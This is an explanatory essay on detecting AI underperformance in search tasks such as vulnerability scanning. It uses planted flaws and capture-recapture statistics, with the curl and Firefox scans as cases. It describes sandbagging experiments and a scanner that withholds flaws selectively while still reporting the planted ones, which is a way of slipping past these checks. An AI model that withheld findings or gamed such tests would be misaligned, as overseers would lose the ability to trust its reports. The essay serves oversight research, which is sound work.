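# Planted flaws and capture-recapture estimates for detecting AI underperformance on search tasks

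## Why a short list of findings is hard to judge

Suppose a company asks an AI model to scan its code base for security flaws, and the model returns a list of thirty. Engineers can try to reproduce each flaw and discard the reports that prove wrong. But however long they study the list, they cannot learn from it whether the code contained thirty flaws, forty or three hundred.

Scanning code for flaws is a search task, which means it produces a list of findings that people can check individually, but they cannot check that the list is complete. Looking for errors in accounts or for relevant documents in an archive are also search tasks. Proofreading has always had this problem, but it has become more pressing because AI models now do much of this searching, often over material that no person will read afterwards, and because a model might deliberately report less than it could.

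Two methods that predate language models help estimate what a list leaves out. One is to plant known flaws in the material and measure the share that a searcher reports. The other, capture-recapture, takes its name from wildlife counts and uses the overlap between independent searchers' lists to estimate how many items none of them found.

### What checking can reach

Checking an item on the list is now often quick. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, describes a program that has AI models write and run a test case for each suspected bug. Mozilla can then dismiss a suspected bug that no test case reproduces.

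Other projects rely more on human judgment. curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received the results of a scan by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected companies because it considered the model dangerously good at finding security flaws. Stenberg's team had expected a long list, but the report on 178,000 lines of code contained five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of review, the team judged only one to be a real vulnerability, of low severity (*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). Three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the other was an ordinary bug.

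In November a newer Anthropic service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team reached a verdict on every one. It accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and rejected one that had the issue backwards. The project had raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability since May, so the May and November counts are not directly comparable.

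No comparable procedure exists for the flaws that Mythos did not report. Many people took the single finding in May as a sign of how well curl's developers had scrutinised their code. Stenberg defended that work but did not accept that little remained to find. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) notes that by late May twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, already a record for the project. About two weeks later, Stenberg (2026) reported in *Daniel's week* that the queue had reached eighteen. A security engineer from Trail of Bits had just spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and produced a list of 22 issues, one of which the curl team was treating as a confirmed vulnerability. By November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year. Some of those reports came in before the Mythos scan, and some of the flaws may have entered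 the code after it, so subtracting Mythos's findings from the total would not show how many flaws it missed.

A respectable list of findings can still leave out many flaws, as happened with Firefox. Early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, a predecessor of Mythos, went through nearly 6,000 files of the browser's code. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, which yielded 22 vulnerabilities, more than all sources together had reported in any month of 2025. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview on the same browser and fixed 271 further vulnerabilities in one release. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity. It also acknowledged that it had not found everything, since its scans mostly covered the files and functions that staff or automated signals had picked out.

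The missing quantity is recall, the share of the items present that a searcher reports. Thirty flaws out of forty is a recall of 75 percent, while thirty out of three hundred is 10 percent. The engineers in the opening example know that thirty flaws were reported, but they also need to know how many there were to find. They have no direct way to get that total for natural flaws, the ones that were in the material before anybody planted any. They know the total for planted flaws (some authors write "seeded") from the start, because somebody put those into the material on purpose and recorded them, in order to score whether the searcher reports them.

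### Four explanations for a missing item

Suppose the engineers expected a flaw in the login code, but the model's list doesn't include one. The flaw may not exist, or it may be too hard for the model to find. The model may have been able to find it but not looked hard enough, for example by skimming the file or stopping early. Or it may have found the flaw and withheld it.

These look the same from outside, and the curl scan is consistent with all of them. curl's developers have polished the code for decades, and other AI tools had prompted two to three hundred bug fixes in the eight to ten months before the scan, so there was less left to find. The model may have been unable to find whatever remained. The Mythos report opened by calling a find in curl's most heavily used parts "unlikely", given how often others had audited them. It listed no problems there, and Stenberg thought that was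 correct. But such an expectation could lead a searcher to put less effort into those parts, and a reader of the report cannot tell whether it did. The report also listed at length the parts of curl that the scan had covered, but this coverage is hard to verify because a model can open a file without examining it carefully.

A model may also hold back findings for innocent reasons. Stenberg noticed that the report's list of ordinary bugs contained hardly any false alarms and presumed that the scan had used a high threshold for certainty. If so, the scan may have discarded real flaws as too doubtful to mention. Most maintainers would welcome a high threshold, but an overseer who wants to know what the model found would not see any flaws it discarded.

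Only the last two explanations, searching too little and not reporting what it found, can be withheld effort, because a model cannot withhold a flaw that does not exist or that it is unable to see. Searching too little is often the operator's doing. A model pointed at the wrong file with a small budget will return a short list even if it withholds no effort. Mozilla credited the large improvement in its results over a few months to more capable models and to its own better techniques for steering them and running them at scale. The comparison between the two Firefox scans therefore mixes ability with effort, and it cannot show how much each contributed.

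A model that is unable to find a flaw may still have underperformed deliberately at an earlier stage. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (Buck Shlegeris and Julian Stastny, Redwood Research, 2025) distinguishes a model that hides an ability it has from one that deliberately fails to develop an ability during training. By the time of the search, the second kind of model really cannot find the flaw. Its list accurately reflects what it can do, and no test of the search can detect the deliberate failure that happened during training.

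### Sandbagging and its two patterns

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, and both parts of that definition make it hard to detect. For a search task on real material, usually nobody knows what the model's ability is. *Propensities Please*, a 2026 paper on exposing models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, argues that sandbagging is harder to detect than other misbehaviour because people measure it against a capability "which might be unknown". A reader can identify a lie about a known fact from the statement itself, but can only judge whether a list of thirty flaws is too short by knowing how many the same model could have found.

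Showing that a model underperformed deliberately is harder still. In the study that introduced the term for AI models, the researchers told the model to give a wrong answer whenever a right one might provide dangerous information, and it complied. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, discusses this alongside another experiment, in which the researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that they would not deploy it if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse with the added instruction than without it, and wrote explicitly in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In both experiments the researchers had supplied the reason for doing badly, and they knew what the model could do because they had also run it without the instruction. Someone judging a list of thirty flaws normally knows neither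 what the model can do nor whether it had a reason to do badly. A count of missed items can show that the model fell short of some standard, but not why. Showing that it left things out on purpose takes other evidence, such as its reasoning or the way its behaviour changes with its incentives.

A count may reveal the pattern of the omissions. Uniform withholding means holding back effort or findings at the same rate on every kind of item, planted or natural. A model withholds uniformly if it finds sixty flaws and reports a random half of them, or if it gives every file half the attention it could. Selective withholding means reporting some kinds of item in full and holding back others, such as those that the overseer (the person or weaker AI model checking the work) is unlikely to find. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026)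 worry about selective withholding by a code scanner with aims of its own, which would report the vulnerabilities its overseer could have found anyway and save the others to exploit later.

Anthropic makes a roughly similar distinction in its own risk assessments. According to a summary by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6 lists "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research separately from "targeted sabotage" of it. The parallel is loose, since sabotage covers much more than leaving items off a list, but the practical difference also applies here. Someone who looks at overall output may notice work that is a little worse everywhere, but most inspections will miss flaws in otherwise excellent work when those flaws occur only in the few places where nobody else can judge it.

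### Why benchmarks do not settle it

One remedy is to test the model on material where the flaws are already known, as benchmarks do. This gives good evidence of ability, but the model may be partly reproducing answers from its training data. Anthropic faced this problem before its Firefox scan. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that asks models to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Anthropic then built a harder test from vulnerabilities that people had previously found in old versions of Firefox. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them, but Anthropic could not tell how far to trust the result because some might have been in the model's training data. It therefore had the model search the current version of Firefox for unknown flaws, which could not have been in that data.

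Switching to new vulnerabilities solved the memory problem but left no answer key. Anthropic could report the percentage found for the old vulnerabilities, but only a count, 22, for the new ones.

Even if memory played no part in the percentage, it may be a poor guide to the new work. A historical test contains only vulnerabilities that somebody found, so it will include few of the kind that people overlook. A high score shows that a model can find the flaws in the test, but not that it used its full ability on this week's scan. A model that withholds effort selectively could do very well on every problem with a published answer. A low score is also hard to interpret, since weak ability and withheld effort can both produce one.

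### A task that is only half checkable

In 2023 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a hypothesis that suggests sandbagging should matter less than all this implies, at least where people can check the work. His "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis holds that if a model can do a task, and people can verify whether it has done it, existing training methods will almost always be enough to make the model do it. The hypothesis excludes wildly superhuman models. Carlsmith illustrates it with an example from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which a computer displays a blue banana only if someone hacks it successfully. Trainers can reward a model when the banana appears, even if the model would otherwise avoid hacking the computer.

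The argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the skill, so a reliable check gives training something to strengthen. The objection is that trainers have nothing to reward if the model never succeeds, and if they cannot do the task themselves, such as hacking a computer, they cannot show it what success looks like. Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis is true. He also stated a weaker version, limited to tasks that people can already do and can therefore supply correct examples for. Much may depend on whether the model can guess what its overseers know how to do. They can train away its failures on those tasks, so withholding ability is risky for a model that cannot tell which tasks they are.

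Search tasks satisfy the hypothesis only in part. Trainers can check whether a model has found a flaw in a file as easily as they can check the banana task, but they cannot check whether it has found all the flaws, because nothing shows when the last one has been found. They can reward every verified report, which does push the model towards reporting more. But if it stops at thirty, they cannot tell whether it missed a thirty-first and should be corrected, or had found them all. In a footnote, Carlsmith gives whether a system has any findable vulnerabilities left as an example of a question that is hard to put to a model unless one can rule out sandbagging.

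After an exercise in detecting models that researchers had set up to underperform deliberately, the UK government's AI Security Institute also cautioned that training this behaviour away may be infeasible for messy, open-ended tasks where it is hard to demonstrate perfect performance. Listing every flaw in a large program is one such task. The institute added that outside testers do not always have the access needed to train a model. Planting flaws requires only permission to edit the material, and comparing lists requires only a second searcher, so testers can use either method on a model they cannot retrain or look inside.

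## Estimating and testing with planted flaws

Planting items to measure a searcher's performance goes back at least to radar operators. Operators of SAGE, the United States' Cold War air-defence system, spent hours watching for aircraft that seldom came. Artificial aircraft on the screen kept them alert, and the number each operator caught gave a running measure of performance. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg proposed a similar method for software, which he called "bebugging". A system would insert random errors into a program, record them and hide their location from the programmer. The programmer's success in finding the planted errors would indicate their success in finding the real ones. Weinberg mainly wanted to train and motivate programmers, who would know that their program contained errors and that they had not put them there. He conceded that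 real bugs are harder to imitate than aircraft on a radar screen, which is still the method's main weakness.

In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM used planted errors to estimate how many errors a program still contained. Richards (1974) set out the mathematics of Mills's proposal in *Computer Software*, a study of software testing done for the US Navy.

### The estimate

Suppose the company in the opening example had planted 20 flaws in its code before the scan, and the model reported 12 of them along with its thirty natural flaws. Write S for the number of planted flaws and s for the number of those that the model reports. Write n for the number of natural flaws it reports and N for the number of natural flaws in the code, which nobody knows. The model's recall on planted flaws is s/S, here 12/20 or 60 percent. Its recall on natural flaws is n/N. If the two are equal, then

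N = nS/s,

which gives 30 × 20/12 = 50. The code would contain about 50 natural flaws, of which the model left out about 20.

This rule has a probability model behind it. Assume that every flaw in the code, planted or natural, is equally likely to be among those the model reports. The chance that a list of n + s flaws contains exactly s planted ones is then

C(S, s) × C(N, n) ÷ C(N + S, n + s),

where C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The product counts the ways to draw s planted and n natural flaws, and the divisor counts all the ways to draw a list of that length. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. Its only unknown is N, so one can try one value after another and see which makes the observed list most probable. Richards gives the answer as nS/s, rounded down to a whole number. In the example, totals of 49 and 50 make the observed list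 equally probable, and every other total makes it less so.

The estimate tends to be too high because s is in the denominator. If the model had reported only eight planted flaws, the estimate would have risen by 25, to 75, but if it had reported sixteen, the estimate would have fallen by only 12.5. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, examines a correction that adds one to each of the three counts (planted flaws, planted flaws reported, all flaws reported) before multiplying and dividing, and subtracts one at the end. In the example this gives 48.5 natural flaws instead of 50. The correction removes nearly all of the bias, and it still gives an answer when the searcher reports no planted flaws, where the simple formula would divide by zero. The report favors it for programs with more than about 50 errors.

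### How much twenty planted flaws can show

Twenty planted flaws are too few to estimate the total precisely. If the model reports each planted flaw independently and with the same probability, the number it reports follows a binomial distribution. Reporting 12 of 20 is then compatible with a true recall anywhere from 36 to 81 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The hypergeometric formula gives an interval for the total, N. The interval contains every value of N for which the chance of reporting at least as many planted flaws as observed, and the chance of reporting at most as many, are both 2.5 percent or more. It runs from 35 to 90, so the model may have missed anywhere from 5 to 60 natural flaws.

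The same problem appears in the early reports. In one example from *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, restated in terms of planting, a program contains 25 planted errors and the searcher reports 25 errors, four of them planted. The estimate is 156 errors, planted ones included, but the 90 percent interval runs from 88 to 328. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, passed on advice that searchers should recover more than 20 planted errors on average for the estimate to be close to unbiased. That is impossible with only 20 planted flaws, even if the searcher finds them all.

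Planting more flaws narrows the interval, up to a point. With 200 planted and 120 reported, the estimate is still 50 and the interval shrinks to roughly 39 to 66. Planting more than that gains little, because chance also affects how many of the natural flaws a searcher catches. Even if the engineers knew that the model's recall was exactly 60 percent, 30 reported natural flaws would be compatible with a total of anywhere from about 40 to 63.

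Mills had a separate calculation for checking a claim that a program contains no more than some number of errors. In the simplest case, the claim is that there are none. Suppose engineers plant ten flaws, and the searcher reports all ten and no natural flaw. If the program had one natural flaw, as easy to find as the planted ones, it would be equally likely to turn up at any place in the order of eleven. It would come last, after all ten planted flaws, one time in eleven. The procedure would therefore have a 10/11 chance, or 91 percent, of exposing the false claim. Reaching 98 percent takes 49 planted flaws, all of them found.

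Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, presented this 91 percent as the probability that the program has no faults. Richards described it more carefully, as the probability that the procedure will reject a false claim. These probabilities can differ greatly. If nearly all programs of a certain size contain flaws, a program that passes a test with ten planted flaws may well still contain unplanted ones, and its engineers should not be 91 percent sure that it has none.

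### Testing for a shortfall

The estimate of 50 natural flaws does not depend on why the model's recall was 60 percent. To test whether the model underperformed, the engineers also need to know the recall that an honest searcher of the same ability would have reached.

Some other tests have such a number built in. On a multiple-choice test, someone who does not know the answers will score at about chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. Neuropsychologists have used this for decades to identify patients who feign impairment, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried it on small language models. The models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer, so this sign is not reliable even on multiple-choice tests. A search task has no chance level to compare against, and a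 model that reports nothing may have been unable to find anything.

Suppose the engineers have good grounds to expect an honest model to report 80 percent of the planted flaws, or 16 out of 20. The binomial distribution gives a probability of 0.032 that such a model reports 12 or fewer, so an alarm set at that threshold will wrongly flag an honest model about one time in thirty. But if the model's recall has fallen to 60 percent, the alarm will sound only 58 percent of the time. Planting more flaws makes the alarm much better at detecting such a shortfall, as the table shows for alarms set to keep the false-alarm rate below 5 percent.

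| Flaws planted | Alarm sounds at | False alarms if recall is 80% | Alarms if recall is 70% | Alarms if recall is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 or fewer | 3.2% | 23% | 58% |
| 50 | 34 or fewer | 3.1% | 43% | 90% |
| 100 | 72 or fewer | 3.4% | 70% | over 99% |

The engineers can plant 20 flaws in each of five scans and add up the results. This gives the same power as planting 100 flaws at once, provided the model behaves the same way in every scan. If they judge each scan separately, they should expect about three false alarms in every hundred scans of an honest model.

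These figures also assume that the model finds each flaw independently, which is doubtful when flaws share a file. Suppose the 20 flaws sit in four files, five to a file. An honest model examines each file with 80 percent probability and finds every flaw in the files it examines. Its average recall is still 80 percent, but 18 percent of the time it skips at least two files and so reports 12 or fewer flaws. That false-alarm rate is nearly six times the one in the table. Engineers can reduce the problem by spreading the planted flaws across many files.

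The same data also allow a direct comparison of two possible recall rates. A model with 60 percent recall is about eight times as likely to report exactly twelve of twenty planted flaws as a model with 80 percent recall. This result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model's recall was 60 percent rather than 80 percent, but it doesn't show why.

To separate deliberate from honest failure in this way, testers have to specify in advance how each would look. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) simulates an agent that gains more from more dangerous answers but is switched off if its total score passes a safety threshold. The paper compares the scores this agent would produce with those of an honestly weak agent, which it models as always giving the safest of five kinds of answer. With a lenient threshold, the test told the two apart almost perfectly. Under the strictest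 threshold, which pushes the scheming agent towards the safest answers as well, the test could become almost useless. The paper also acknowledges that an advanced agent might foresee the test and sandbag in a way that avoids it. With planted flaws, testers usually define honest behaviour by a single number, the expected recall, so a model that underperforms only as far as that number will look honest.

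### Where the expected recall can come from

The expected detection rate could come from the same model's record on earlier planted flaws, but that record is also an estimate. If the 80 percent comes from one earlier scan in which the model reported 16 of 20, the engineers are comparing two small samples. Even if the model had not changed, a drop as large as 16 to 12 would occur about 15 percent of the time, not 3 percent. And if the model was already holding back in the earlier scan, its record will make the later shortfall look normal.

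A second model can supply a minimum for how many planted flaws the model under training should find. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the AI Security Institute, discusses models that avoid giving their best answer in training, such as a debater that could find the flaw in an opponent's argument but avoids doing so. The agenda suggests sampling many answers from a trusted model and taking the best to estimate a lower bound on what the model under training should be able to discover. For planted flaws, engineers would run a weaker but trusted model many times and pool what it finds. A stronger model ought to find at least as much. But this minimum may be low. If the trusted model finds half of the planted flaws, the engineers can only flag a model that reports five or fewer out of twenty, and a model that has cut its recall from 80 to 60 percent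 will almost never report so few.

More training can also bring out a model's abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which describes the institute's exercise with deliberately underperforming models, found that an unusually large improvement after training was a somewhat useful sign of sandbagging. It could also cause false alarms, because an honest model may improve a lot from training on the task.

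The test is unreliable if the engineers expect too much or too little of the model. If they expect it to find 80 percent of the flaws but it can find only 65 percent when searching honestly, it will set off the alarm at 12 about 40 percent of the time. If it can find 95 percent, it can leave out about one in six of the flaws it finds and still look like an honest searcher with a recall of 80 percent. The second mistake is more worrying because a model that has always hidden part of its ability will also have led its overseers to expect too little.

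### Two assumptions about the planted flaws

The estimate of the total rests on the assumption that planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find. If they are not, the estimate is off by the ratio of the two recalls. For example, if a model reports 80 percent of the planted flaws but only 40 percent of the natural ones, the estimate will be half the true total.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives an example of how this could happen. A program contains 2,000 errors, including 100 planted ones. Of the 2,000, 60 percent are easy to find, 30 percent medium and 10 percent hard. A searcher finds 40 percent of the easy errors, a sixth of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, for a total of 580. If the planted errors have the same mix of difficulty, the searcher should find 29 of the 100, and the estimate is the correct 2,000. If all 100 planted errors had been easy,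 the searcher would have found 40 of them, and the estimate would have been 1,450, which is 550 too low.

The report's remedy is to plant errors in the same proportions as the natural ones, which requires knowing those proportions. Pfleeger suggests taking them from the records of similar past projects, but notes that seemingly similar projects may differ in unexpected ways. Farr calls equal findability "an impossible assumption to check", especially late in development, when testers have removed the easy errors and those that remain are subtle and very hard to find. This is a problem for AI searches of mature software such as curl or Firefox, where most of the easy flaws are gone. Flaws that an engineer can invent in an afternoon are probably easier to find than those that have survived twenty years of review, and in some experiments planted flaws have been easier to find than natural ones.

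The test for a shortfall does not need this assumption. It compares the model's recall on the planted flaws with the recall expected on those same flaws, so the planted flaws can be much easier to find than the natural ones as long as the expected recall accounts for the difference. A planted set can therefore show that a model reported fewer flaws than it could have, even if the set is useless for estimating how many natural flaws are left.

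Both the estimate and the test also assume that the searcher does not treat planted flaws differently from natural ones for any reason other than difficulty. Mills's human testers had little reason to treat planted errors differently, even if they recognised one. An AI model that is trying to look diligent while holding things back does have a reason, and models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

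Ordinary engineering practice may make planted flaws easier to recognize. Planted flaws are dangerous if somebody forgets to remove them, and removing them can introduce new errors. A sensible precaution is to plant only flaws that consist of one or two added lines, which are easy to remove. But this gives the planted flaws a pattern that natural flaws lack.

### How selective withholding passes unnoticed

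Two hypothetical models search the same code, which contains 50 natural flaws and 20 planted ones. Each model finds 40 of the natural flaws and 16 of the planted ones, a recall of 80 percent for both kinds. Each then reports 30 of the natural flaws it found and withholds the other ten.

One of them withholds uniformly. It drops a quarter of everything it finds, so it reports 12 planted flaws, and its results match the example above. The alarm sounds, and the estimated total of 50 is correct. The engineers do not know why 20 natural flaws are missing from the list, but they have good reason to look for them.

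The other model withholds selectively and reports all 16 of the planted flaws it found. The engineers expected exactly that number, so they suspect nothing. Their estimate of the natural flaws is 30 × 20/16 = 37.5, so they conclude that the list lacks seven or eight, when it really lacks 20. The estimate is even lower than the 40 natural flaws the model found.

| | Withholds uniformly | Withholds selectively |
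|---|---|---|
| Natural flaws found, of 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Natural flaws reported | 30 | 30 |
| Planted flaws found, of 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Planted flaws reported | 12 | 16 |
| Alarm at 12 or fewer | sounds | silent |
| Estimated natural total | 50 | 37.5 |

The 95 percent interval around 37.5 runs from 31 to 57. It includes the true total of 50 only because 20 planted flaws give an imprecise estimate. With 200 planted flaws, of which the model reports 160, the interval would end at about 46. Planting more flaws reduces random error, but if the model withholds flaws selectively, the estimate stays wrong and the engineers only become more confident in it.

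Mills's check that a program is clean fails in the same way. If a model reports all ten planted flaws and conceals every natural one, the check still gives 91 percent confidence that the program is clean.

A model may withhold flaws selectively even if it recognises none of the planted ones. If the overseer wrote the planted flaws, they are the kind the overseer can think of. The code scanner that worried Finke and colleagues would report them, since it withholds only what its overseer would have missed. To catch it, the engineers would have to plant flaws that appear too hard for them to find. An outside specialist might write these. Rare flaws from the history of other projects might also work, though a model may remember those from its training data.

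Treating planted and natural flaws differently can also make an honest model look bad. Suppose a model notices that some flaws seem artificial, assumes they are left over from a test, and omits them because they aren't worth a maintainer's time. It might report all 40 of the natural flaws it found but only 12 of the 20 planted ones. This would trigger the alarm and raise the estimate of natural flaws to about 67, even though the model had withheld nothing anyone wanted. Instructing the model to report every flaw, including any that look deliberate, would remove this reason for omitting them, but the model would then know that planted flaws may be present.

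### Planting that leaves no statistical trace

For some search problems, it is possible to prove that planted items resemble natural ones. These are constraint satisfaction problems, where the task is to find values for many variables that satisfy a long list of rules. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. A proposed colouring is quick to check, but if a searcher says it found none, there is generally no quick way to tell whether one exists.

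Planting a solution removes that doubt. In *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) first give each point a random colour, then add random links only between points of different colours. The original colours are therefore a valid colouring of the finished network. For testing a searcher, it matters whether such a network differs from one with links placed entirely at random.

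They found that, in the limit of very large networks, planting a solution leaves the properties of the problem unchanged below a certain density of links. They called this "quiet" planting. In trials on networks of 100,000 points with five colours, a standard solver made the same progress on planted and random networks. Their argument relied on methods from statistical physics, and at the time mathematicians had proved the equivalence only for somewhat sparser networks. *The replica symmetric phase of random constraint satisfaction problems* (2018) later proved it for a broad class of problems, up to a precise threshold. Below that threshold, any property that almost certainly holds for large random problems also almost certainly holds for large planted ones, and vice versa.

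This comes close to what Mills had to assume. A solver has no statistical cue for treating the planted networks differently, so its success rate on them should carry over to random ones. But a hidden solution may also be too hard to find. Krzakala and Zdeborová describe a range of densities in which a random network has no valid colouring but the planted one does, and none of the leading algorithms they tried could find it in a reasonable time. A solver that fails there may have been trying as hard as it could. With five colours, the planted solution becomes easy to find once there are more than 16 links per point on average, but the planting is no longer quiet at that density. A test of effort therefore needs sparser networks, on which honest solvers are known to succeed.

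Simple planting does not work for every problem. In satisfiability, each variable is either true or false, and each rule gives values for a few variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its given value. The obvious way to plant a solution is to choose all the variables' values first and keep only random rules that they satisfy. A rule with three variables has eight possible combinations of given values, and the planted solution rules out only the one in which all three are wrong. In the remaining seven, each variable's given value matches the planted solution four times out of seven. This small excess over half lets a simple majority vote over the rules recover the solution quickly, as Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry*.

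Researchers have since found ways to suppress the excess. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) describes methods that make right and wrong demands equally common, and ranks them from less to more quiet. Ahmadi and colleagues extended this to several planted solutions at once and let the designer choose how much the solutions differ. This matters for testing because a solver can exploit planted solutions that are too similar. Their guarantee covers only statistical-query algorithms, which learn about the rules only through averages over many of them. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, solves their problems unless the designer adds a little noise. A planted problem is therefore quiet only relative to some class of solvers, and another class may solve it easily.

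Nobody has a comparable proof for flaws in code, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The colouring results compare two methods of generating problems, both of which mathematicians can define exactly. Natural flaws come from programmers' misunderstandings, haste and changes of plan, and no formula describes how often each kind occurs or where. A planted colouring problem also starts with the solution and builds the whole network around it, whereas an engineer who plants a flaw usually edits a finished program, whose comments, tests and neighbouring code still fit the correct version. If the original program was public, a model that saw it in training might notice the change however natural it looked.

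People who plant flaws in real software, as the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge did, therefore have to show by experiment that the planted flaws can't be told apart from natural ones. They can mix the two kinds and see whether a person or a model can sort them. If the sorter succeeds, the planted flaws are unsuitable for testing a model that might selectively withhold flaws it finds. A more capable model may still be able to tell them apart even if the sorter fails.

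## Estimating missed items from the overlap between searchers

In 1896 the Danish biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen studied young plaice with a method that ecologists now call capture-recapture. Researchers catch some animals, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and count how many are marked. If a biologist marks ten turtles in a lake and a week later catches fifteen, five of them marked, then the first catch probably took about a third of the turtles, so the lake holds about thirty.

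The same reasoning works for flaws in code. The flaws correspond to the animals, and each searcher's report corresponds to a catch, which statisticians call a list. Nobody has to mark the flaws, because an engineer can compare two lists to find the overlap, which is the set of flaws that appear on both.

### The estimate from two lists

The company in the opening example has a list of thirty natural flaws from one model. It now runs a second model on the same code. The second model reports 25 flaws, and 15 of them are also on the first list. Write n1 and n2 for the lengths of the two lists and m for the overlap. The engineers cannot measure the first model's recall on all the flaws in the code, but they can measure it on the 25 that the second model found. It is m/n2, here 15/25 or 60 percent. If the first model's recall on all N flaws is the same, then n1/N = m/n2, and so

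N = n1 × n2 ÷ m,

which gives 30 × 25/15 = 50. The two lists contain 40 different flaws between them, so both models missed about ten. This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula, named after Petersen and Frederick Lincoln, who applied the idea to waterfowl in 1930.

Mills used the same formula for planted errors, but here the second model's finds take the place of the planted ones. The engineers no longer have to imitate natural flaws, since every flaw on the second list is natural. But the list includes only the flaws that the second model could find, which causes most of the method's problems.

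Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, set out the probabilities behind the formula. Suppose one inspector detects each defect with probability p and another, independently, with probability q. Both detect a given defect with probability pq, only the first with p(1 − q), only the second with q(1 − p), and neither with (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of the first and last probabilities equals the product of the middle two. The number of defects both inspectors missed should therefore be about the number only the first found, times the number only the second found, divided by the number both found. In the example, that is 15 × 10/15, or ten. The calculation requires two lists, because a single list has no overlap.

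Like the estimate from planted flaws, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate tends to be slightly too high in small samples. Douglas Chapman's 1951 correction is

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1.

This correction, which the 1977 Air Force report also examined for planted errors, lowers the example's estimate from 50 to 49.4. Chance affects the estimate much more than this small bias does. The 95 percent interval, calculated in the same way as for planted flaws, runs from 42 to 70, so there may be anywhere from 2 to 30 flaws that both models missed.

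### What the formula assumes

The population of flaws has to stay fixed while the searchers work, so both models must scan the same version of the code. The reports curl received during 2026 do not meet this condition, because its developers were fixing old flaws and adding new code all year. If they had fixed every flaw found by one scan before the next began, the overlap would have been zero however thorough both scans were.

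Engineers must remove false reports and match the rest correctly, so that two descriptions of one flaw count as one flaw. The searchers' lists must also be independent, meaning that one searcher finding a flaw does not change the chance that the other finds it. This assumption fails if a model can read the other searcher's report, either directly or on a public bug tracker.

Finally, at least one searcher must be equally likely to report every flaw. Statisticians call the chance that a searcher reports a given flaw the flaw's capture probability, and variation in this probability between flaws heterogeneity. Some flaws are much harder to find than others, so this assumption usually fails for both searchers.

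### Why the estimate is usually too low

Let p be the first searcher's capture probability for a flaw and q the second's, and let both vary from flaw to flaw. Write E[p] for the average of p over all N flaws. The first list will then contain about N × E[p] flaws, the second about N × E[q], and the overlap about N × E[pq]. Putting these into the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives

N × E[p] × E[q] ÷ E[pq].

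If p is the same for every flaw, E[pq] equals E[p] × E[q] and the estimate is correct however much q varies, so equal capture probability in one list is enough. But if the flaws that are easy for one searcher are also easy for the other, E[pq] is larger than E[p] × E[q] and the estimate is too low.

The error can be large. For example, a program might have 100 flaws, of which 50 are easy to find and 50 are hard. Two searchers each have a 90 percent chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10 percent chance of finding any hard one. Each list will contain about 50 flaws. The overlap will be about 41, nearly all of them easy, so the estimate is 50 × 50/41, or about 61. Since the lists contain about 59 different flaws, the engineers would conclude that about two are missing, when the true number is about 41.

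When searchers specialise, the estimate is too high instead of too low. If the flaws that are easy for one searcher are hard for the other, each list still contains 50 flaws, but the overlap falls to nine and the estimate rises to 278. Overestimation is probably less common than underestimation. *Probit models for capture-recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (2014) calls heterogeneity "a common culprit in the underestimation of abundance" in wildlife studies.

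Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by making one list a random sample of the flaws. If an expert examines a random tenth of the files and finds every flaw in them, each flaw in the program has the same one-in-ten chance of appearing on the expert's list. The estimate then works even if the model's list is biased towards easy flaws. This is expensive, though, and the estimate still leaves out flaws that neither the expert nor the model can see.

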